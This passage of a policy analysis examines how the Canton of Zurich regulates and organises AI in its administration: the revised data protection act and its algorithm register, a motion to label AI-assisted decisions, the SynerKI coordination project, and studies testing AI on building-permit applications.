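The government thought the study's ethical checklists could be useful for the public register. In 2024 it intended to revise them to fit the legal and data protection checks that projects already go through. The answers in the transparency report would then form the basis of the public entry. The government also repeated the rule that officials who cannot clearly answer "no" to a screening question must answer "yes". The pilot team's "no" to the question about statistical models of human behaviour was debatable,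 so under this rule it would probably have had to be a "yes".

More assessments mean more work for the data protection commissioner, who checks the riskier projects in advance. During the debate, Jacqueline Fehr, the member of the Government Council responsible for the bill, called the office a bottleneck. She said its shortage of staff already delayed projects and sometimes stopped them, and she asked the council for more staff. The revised act also makes the commissioner responsible for public access to official information, so the office will need additional staff even if the number of AI projects does not grow.

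### A formal law for profiling

The revised act defines profiling as the automated evaluation of information to analyse important personal characteristics or predict how a person will develop. A public body may do this only if a formal law (an act of parliament) provides for it. An estimate of a prisoner's risk of reoffending clearly fits the definition. Predicting the course of a child protection case might also fit. The government mentioned this use in 2021, when the Zurich University of Applied Sciences was studying with the canton's youth office whether statistical models could make such predictions. If officials used them to decide about a particular child, the general principles of administrative law would not be a sufficient legal basis.

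The act loosens the requirements for pilots. A public body may process special personal data in a pilot for up to five years without a formal law if the Government Council or, in a municipality, the municipal executive approves. The government's bill had excluded biometric recognition in public spaces, such as automatic face recognition, from these pilots, but the Cantonal Council removed that exclusion.

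This was one of the main reasons the Greens and the Alternative List voted against the whole act, according to the Cantonal Council's *Gesetz über die Information und den Datenschutz (IDG), Totalrevision* (2026). The Social Democrats shared the criticism but voted in favour, partly because the act brought more clarity about algorithmic decision systems. The council passed the act by 153 votes to 24. The 24 opponents did not oppose the register, and Benjamin Krähenmann of the Greens had counted the check for possible violations of fundamental rights among the act's good points.

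### Does the register help the person affected?

People can learn from the register that an office uses a system, but not whether the office used it on them. Two other duties are meant to help with this. When a public body collects personal data, it must inform people that it may use algorithmic decision systems. If someone asks what data the body has about them, it must also disclose whether such a system processed the data.

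Suppose a student applies for an education grant, an area where the government saw potential for complex systems in 2021. The application form would have to mention that the office may use such a system, and the student could look up its purpose in the register. If the office refused the grant, the student could ask for their data and learn whether the system had processed it. But they would have to know that they could ask, and ask before the deadline for an appeal. None of these duties would require the refusal letter to mention the system, although the office would still have to give the student reasons.

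A student who wanted more than the register entry, such as test results, could request the documents. The revised act makes such requests easier. Access is normally free, and the public body must deal with a request within 30 days or at least give a summary response. *Gesetz über die Information und den Datenschutz (IDG), Totalrevision* (2025), the Cantonal Council's minutes of the second day of debate on 24 November, explains that the person then has 20 days to ask for conciliation, and that the commissioner can issue a recommendation if conciliation fails. Previously the next step was the administrative court, where cases could take up to two years.

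However, the act exempts proposals, statements and minutes relating to the business of the Government Council and the municipal executives from public access, without requiring anyone to weigh the interests in each case. If a municipal executive discussed whether a scoring system was fair enough to buy, the public could read the register entry but not the minutes of that discussion. Municipalities may waive the exemption.

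### The motion to label decisions

Two weeks after losing the votes on § 13a, Yuste and Mäder submitted Motion 314/2025 with Krähenmann and Manuel Sahli. It would require authorities to label decisions based wholly or partly on complex systems if those decisions affect people or companies and may affect their fundamental rights. In *Kennzeichnungspflicht für KI-gestützte staatliche Entscheide*, Yuste, Mäder and colleagues (2025) argue that people can only exercise their rights to be heard and to effective legal protection if they know that AI was involved.

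The argument is convincing for a risk score that largely determines a decision. The person affected would receive the label without having to search or ask for it, and in time to appeal. "Partly" is harder to define when an official uses a chatbot to summarise a file or polish a letter. If such uses count, most letters may eventually carry the label, and it will no longer help people recognise the decisions they should question.

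The motion also leaves out simple systems. The payout robot would appear in the register, but its payments would carry no label, even if a programming error made them wrong. This gap is strange if the aim is to help people challenge mistakes, though it makes more sense if the aim is to warn them about decisions whose logic is hard to follow.

The motion's claim that the administration's use of complex systems was already "considerable" in 2021 is wrong, or at least badly supported. The motion cites the government's reply to a question that Yuste and Mäder had themselves helped to submit, but there the government said that the administration hardly used such systems, and did not use them at all in formal administrative procedures. Even with the police tools included, the inventory contains only a handful of complex systems. The case for labels does not need the claim, because it depends on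 how authorities use AI now and in future.

### Does the canton need a general AI law?

The Government Council has preferred to deal with AI through existing laws and the revised IDG. In 2021 it considered additional rules premature. In 2024 it argued that the register clause, the ethical impact assessment and the questions still to be settled in the register project would provide suitable quality control, including for future developments. The council may also prefer this approach because it wants to attract companies. Netzwoche's *Warum Zürich für eine möglichst schlanke KI-Regulierung kämpft* (2026), an interview with the council's president, Carmen Walker Späh, presents the canton as an aspiring global AI hub fighting for the leanest possible regulation.

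A good argument for this approach is that the legal requirements for a tax assessment differ from those for a prison sentence, and a general act could hardly set out both in enough detail. But it relies on someone checking the specialist laws and on common standards for what those laws leave open. Krähenmann pointed out in the 2025 debate that there were still no generally applicable quality requirements for AI in the administration. On the same day as the motion on labels, six members from six parties submitted a postulate, *Kantonale KI-Governance* (Yuste, Mäder and colleagues, 2025), which calls for ethical, technical and fundamental rights standards for complex systems.

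After the vote in March 2026, the government still had to complete the ordinances and had not set a date for the new act and its duties to take effect. According to datenrecht.ch, mid-2027 was likely. Until the new act takes effect, the 2007 act applies, and no public body has to keep a register.

In August 2026 several organisations, parties and individuals challenged the canton's revised police act before the Federal Supreme Court, as Inside IT's *Beschwerde gegen KI im Zürcher Polizeigesetz* (2026) reports. One of the complainants, the digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft, objects in *«Minority Report» in Zürich* (2026) to AI systems that would combine sensitive data from different sources and derive probabilities about individuals. An act of parliament can satisfy the IDG's requirement of a formal law for such profiling, but the court still has to consider whether what the police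 act permits is compatible with fundamental rights.

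## Staff guidance, AI services and coordination

Until the revised IDG takes effect, cantonal officials who want to use AI must rely on existing law, written guidance and advice from colleagues in other offices. The canton began providing this guidance and advice through pilots. In July 2026 the Government Council approved the SynerKI project to turn the pilots into a permanent service.

### What officials had by March 2025

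In November 2024 Jonas Erni, a member of the Cantonal Council, submitted seven questions about the risks of AI, all of which he had generated with AI. When the Government Council replied in March 2025, it doubted that this was in the spirit of the law, which gives only council members the right to demand such information. It had written its own answer without AI, because political communication would be hollowed out if public bodies exchanged only machine-written texts. The reply lists the help available to staff:

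- a leaflet on freely accessible online AI generators such as ChatGPT;
- guidelines on information security, intended to prevent misuse of data and unauthorised access;
- an internal advice office for questions about AI, which was running as a pilot;
- awareness campaigns and courses, some of which cover ethics.

The leaflet existed by May 2024, when the State Chancellery mentioned it in its lecture at the University of Zurich. The government's reply does not explain what the leaflet permits or forbids. Whatever the leaflet's rules are, § 7 of the 2007 IDG requires public bodies to protect information with appropriate measures, and officials are bound by official secrecy. An official who pastes a grant applicant's file into a public chatbot discloses it to an outside company, which is hard to reconcile with either duty. Using the chatbot to shorten a published press release discloses no confidential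 information.

For upper-secondary teachers, too, the general rules on confidentiality, information security and data protection apply unchanged to AI tools, according to the *Merkblatt generative KI* (2025) from the canton's office for upper-secondary and vocational schools (Mittelschul- und Berufsbildungsamt). Some municipalities have written their own guidance, such as Langnau am Albis's *Merkblatt zur Nutzung von Online-KI-Generatoren*.

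Erni also asked whether the canton would create a regulator or supervisory commission for AI. The government said it had no such plans because existing committees and supervisory bodies had so far proved sufficient. Elsewhere in its reply, it argued that nobody can assess the risk of AI in general, since the risk depends on the use, the type of system and the data. This is a reasonable argument for leaving supervision to bodies that know each field. But the only supervisor the government named was the data protection commissioner, and many of the problems Braun Binder identified lie outside data protection. The government largely left unanswered Erni's question about who is accountable for a wrong decision by an AI system. It referred to the IDG and to the planned register, which could show which body is responsible for a system.

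### Who does what in SynerKI

SynerKI is part of the Digital Administration Strategy 2025+, which the Government Council adopted in 2025 to succeed the 2018 to 2023 strategy. A steering committee for digital administration and IT chooses the projects that carry out the strategy, and the committee included SynerKI in the 2026 portfolio.

The Government Council's *Künstliche Intelligenz (Projekt SynerKI)* (2026), the decision of 1 July, describes the problem that the project should solve. Various offices had started AI projects without consistent coordination, and the directorates had no systematic part in them. The new structure leaves the staff in their existing offices and divides the work between them:

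| Office | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Coordination office in the State Chancellery | Standards and guidelines, planning, assessing proposed uses, communication, running the AES register |
| Other digital administration staff in the State Chancellery | Legal advice, legal analysis of shared tools, help with organisational change |
| IT office | Technical advice, building and running the AI service platform, moving pilots into operation |
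| Statistics and data office | Advice and standards on data science and ethics, pilot projects |
| Personnel office | Training for staff and managers |

The statistics and data office, which helped build the prototype for sorting parliamentary submissions, was called the Statistical Office until 1 July 2026, when it was renamed under the *Verordnung über das Amt für Statistik und Daten* (2026). Its competence centre for data science helps other offices with machine learning and AI.

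The directorates, the State Chancellery and the cantonal police send representatives to an AI expert group. The canton is also testing the use of volunteer "AI enablers", who receive training and then help colleagues in their own offices. The pilot has places for about 30 people.

### The platform and its first tools

The IT office will run the AI service platform, which has four parts:

- *Basic services* are AI tools for all staff.
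- *Specialist applications* support the procedures of a single office.
- *Standard components* are technical building blocks that several tools can share.
- The *AI lab* is a secure environment for trying out ideas.

The main reason for building a platform is to let staff use AI with sensitive data, which they should not enter into a public chatbot. The government also wants to reduce the risks of commercial products, but it will still use cloud services where they are lawful and suitable.

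The first two basic services will be TranscriboZH, which transcribes speech, and KlartextZH, which helps staff write in plain language. About 1,000 people were piloting them by July 2026.

The work has two stages. In the first, which began in early 2026, the canton is building the platform, opening the two tools to all staff and revising the leaflet on online generators. The second stage, from 2027, is regular operation with more tools, more training and a larger network of enablers.

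### Costs and checks

The project costs CHF 2.77 million, most of it for the IT office, and operation will cost CHF 3.87 million a year from 2027. Neither figure includes staff. The government approved 24.5 new posts, which will add CHF 4.29 million a year from 2027 and bring annual running costs to about CHF 8.2 million.

The government classed the project and operating costs as "tied" expenditure, which is spending that existing law makes necessary and that the executive can approve itself. It argued that the cantonal constitution requires an efficient administration and that the administration now needs AI to be efficient. That reasoning would make almost any useful software legally necessary. The Cantonal Council still votes on the annual budget, but the 2026 budget contained only CHF 300,000 of the CHF 2.76 million due that year. The offices have to offset the rest where they can.

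The government plans three checks on results. The project managers will report on progress and risks every quarter. Twice a year, they will also assess how far the organisation, technology and services have progressed, including whether offices are using the approved resources for their intended purpose. About once a year, the canton will measure its "AI maturity" using an established model.

These checks should show delays and unused posts, but they may reveal little about whether AI improves the administration's work. An office could become more "mature" by using more AI, even if its decisions were no faster or better. The plan does not mention measuring time saved, errors or complaints. After the project ends, the coordination office will take over the twice-yearly assessment and so will judge its own work.

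### From enquiry to operation

Suppose the office that awards education grants wants software to find missing documents in applications. The table shows how this invented case would move through the structure as it stood in July 2026.

| Step | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Enquiry | The grants office contacts the advice office | Running as a pilot; ethics advice to be added in stage one |
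| 2. Definition | The grants office settles the purpose, the users and the personal data it needs | Existing guidance |
| 3. Data protection | It assesses the effects on applicants and, if there are special risks, submits the project to the commissioner | Existing duty |
| 4. Selection | The coordination office lists the proposal and ranks it against others | List and criteria in stage one; standard procedure planned for stage two |
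| 5. Trial | The statistics and data office helps to build and test a prototype | Pilots already exist; AI lab under construction |
| 6. Operation | The IT office runs the software as a specialist application | Selected projects in stage one; wider service planned for stage two |
| 7. Register | The grants office assesses the effects on fundamental rights and, if the software may affect them, lists it | Planned; depends on the revised IDG |

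The second step follows the data protection commissioner's leaflet for AI projects, which advises public bodies to define specific uses before they choose a product. The grants office might find that it only needs the software to check whether a document is there, not to read the parents' tax assessment.

The first three steps were already possible in July 2026, and offices had carried out many pilots. The weak point was moving from pilot to operation. The sorting prototype apparently failed at this stage, and even TranscriboZH and KlartextZH were not yet in operation.

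The decision gives no one in the new structure the power to refuse a system. The coordination office can deny a proposal support by ranking it low, but another office with its own budget might go ahead anyway. In October 2024 the government had left open who should approve AI systems, and SynerKI does not settle that question.

### Two studies on building permits

Building permits are a good test of what AI could do for the administration, because applications are numerous and the rules are complicated. In January 2024, Sonja Rueff-Frenkel and other members of the Cantonal Council submitted Postulate 40/2024. They asked how AI could reduce the building authorities' workload and speed up permits, and whether the law would have to change.

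The canton's Building Directorate commissioned the University of Applied Sciences Northwestern Switzerland (FHNW) to study the whole procedure. The Innovation Sandbox for AI, a cantonal programme in which companies and public bodies test AI together, tried out models on real applications.

Jost, Schneider and Walzer (2026), in *Studie zur Evaluation des KI-/Automatisierungspotenzials im Baubewilligungsverfahren*, reviewed similar projects elsewhere, held workshops and watched staff at work in four offices. They found that much of the work begins before anyone submits an application. In Winterthur, where private individuals submit an estimated 80% of applications, many people phone to ask which procedure they need. In the village of Kleinandelfingen, the municipal clerk also heads the building office, which handles 40 to 45 applications a year and spends much of its time on such questions.

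Digital submission had not solved this problem. Winterthur reported that the quality of applications had tended to fall in recent years despite the introduction of the canton's platform, eBaugesucheZH, which becomes compulsory in April 2027. In Kleinandelfingen, staff said the whole digital file freezes when they ask an applicant for a missing document. The city of Zurich, by contrast, rarely has to reject an application, which Jost and colleagues attributed largely to the advice sessions it offers beforehand.

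The study identified 15 fields of action and rated better initial information, guided forms and automatic checks before submission as having the greatest short-term potential. It recommended a pilot in one or more municipalities. Its evidence for time savings is limited because it relied on observation and expert judgement and did not measure any effects.

### What the models could read in a building plan

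*KI bei Baubewilligungen*, by the Innovation-Sandbox für Künstliche Intelligenz, reports how well eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered questions about the plans for an apartment building. The town of Kloten supplied real building permit applications with the applicants' consent. The sandbox team wrote the questions and the correct answers, and asked each model every question three times to see whether its answers were consistent. A separate AI model scored the answers from 0 to 10. There were 3,336 tests in total, which would fit 139 questions asked three times of each model.

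The models were good at recognising the type of plan and the direction a balcony faces. They could read printed information such as the scale if the resolution was high enough. But they could not reliably measure distances to a road or boundary, add up long chains of dimensions or count the windows in a complex façade. They counted items well when colours marked them, as with fire doors.

These results come from a single case and from 2025 models, so the failures are probably weak evidence of what current models can do. The sandbox team warned that such findings soon become outdated. Its cost estimate is more robust, since even an extensive pre-check cost less than CHF 2 per application, although this excludes staff time to introduce and supervise the software.

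The team then built a prototype for small projects such as solar panels and heat pumps, which often need only a notification instead of a full permit. The user enters an address and chooses one of eight project types. The software looks up protected zones and other restrictions on official maps and uses a fixed table of rules to determine the procedure. If several rules apply, it selects the most demanding procedure. It uses generative AI only after this step, to check the uploaded documents, for instance to see whether the plan shows the heat pump.

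In the canton's terms, the prototype combines a simple system with a complex one, and the team used fixed rules wherever the law was clear. The answer can still be wrong because the maps sometimes differ from the legally binding municipal zoning rules.

The team left open whether 95% accuracy would be enough for the AI checks or whether they needed 99%. If each application goes through ten independent checks, about 60% of applications will be processed without a software error when each check is 95% accurate, compared with about 90% when each is 99% accurate.

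### What the canton decided about permits

According to the Government Council's report on the postulate, *KI im Baubewilligungsverfahren* (2026), neither study settled whether the law would have to change. The Council wanted to clarify data protection, copyright in plans, liability and other legal questions before introducing any particular tool.

According to the legal chapter of the sandbox report, current law allows AI to help prepare a decision on a building project but not to make it. An authority that offers a voluntary pre-check must make clear that the result is not binding, because applicants might otherwise rely on a wrong answer and hold the authority responsible. So the canton would need a new legal basis to automate decisions fully, but probably not to use AI to tell applicants that a document is missing.

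The government published its report on 25 March 2026, a month before the date on the final version of the FHNW study. It did not decide to introduce any of the tools. The responsible offices will examine and rank the proposals, then decide whether to add any to eBaugesucheZH or other software. Trials with selected municipalities are possible. The government warned against overloading staff who were still introducing the platform, and asked the Cantonal Council to close the postulate.

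SynerKI may not help with the next step, because municipalities decide most building applications and SynerKI's services are for the canton's central administration and the cantonal police. A small municipality such as Kleinandelfingen, which already relies on an outside engineering firm to examine applications, would need another source of support.

### Is the advice office big enough, and independent enough?

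The pilot advice office handled about two enquiries a week, or roughly 100 a year. The government counts it among the services that are in demand. The figure is low compared with the roughly 1,000 people using the two pilot tools, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what the enquiries were about. The leaflet may answer most questions, or many staff may use AI without asking anyone.

SynerKI provides one full-time-equivalent post for advice in 2026 and 1.35 from 2027. At the pilot's rate of enquiries, one post allows about two working days for each, which is enough for most questions but not for a thorough review of a system that assesses people. From 2027, the statistics and data office has a fifth of a post for advice on ethics and data science together, although its staff may also do ethical work within projects. About 21 of the structure's 27.9 posts are for building and running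 technology.

The division of roles is a more serious problem. The coordination office promotes the use of AI, sets standards for it and runs the register that should let the public scrutinise it. It will also coordinate answers to parliamentary questions about AI. The statistics and data office builds pilots and advises on their ethics. Combining these roles makes practical sense, because people who have built systems know what can go wrong and can write standards that others can follow. But an office whose success depends on wider use of AI has little incentive to tell a colleague to abandon a project. The data protection commissioner provides an outside check, but only on data protection.

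### What Postulate 325/2025 would add

In September 2025, Yuste and colleagues submitted a postulate on AI governance that concerns many of these gaps. The Government Council agreed to accept it that December, and the Cantonal Council referred it to the government on 23 February 2026. In the July decision, the government called SynerKI an important foundation for its answer to the postulate. The table compares the postulate's five demands with that decision. The last column does not come from the government.

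| Demand | What SynerKI contributes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical, legal and technical standards | Offices responsible for writing them | Their content and whether they will be binding |
| Clear responsibilities | A division of tasks | Who can refuse a system |
| Procedures for managing risks, including any approvals | Legal and ethical advice | A common procedure for approval |
| Democratic oversight and public information | An office to run the register | Oversight from outside the administration |
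| A strategy with aims, uses and a timetable | An "AI roadmap" for the administration | The canton's wider aims |

The government had two years to answer the postulate on building permits. If it has the same time to answer this one, its answer will be due in February 2028. SynerKI should have been in regular operation for a year by then.

The Cantonal Council may strengthen its own oversight sooner. The council's *Stärkung der IKT-Aufsicht durch den Kantonsrat* (2025) records a November 2025 debate on a proposal by Martin Huber of the Liberals for a temporary committee on digitalisation. Huber cited IT projects that had cost two or three times their budget. Mäder complained that each existing committee had only a partial view, and Selma L'Orange Seigo of the Greens said that the council lacked suitable structures for overseeing IT. Their criticism is hard to reconcile with the government's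 view, eight months earlier, that existing structures were sufficient for AI.

The proposal needed provisional support from 60 members, received it from 135, and went to a committee for review. Yuste's Social Democrats voted against it, although their own postulate had raised the idea of a supervisory commission. They expected a motion from the finance and audit committees to achieve the same aim faster.
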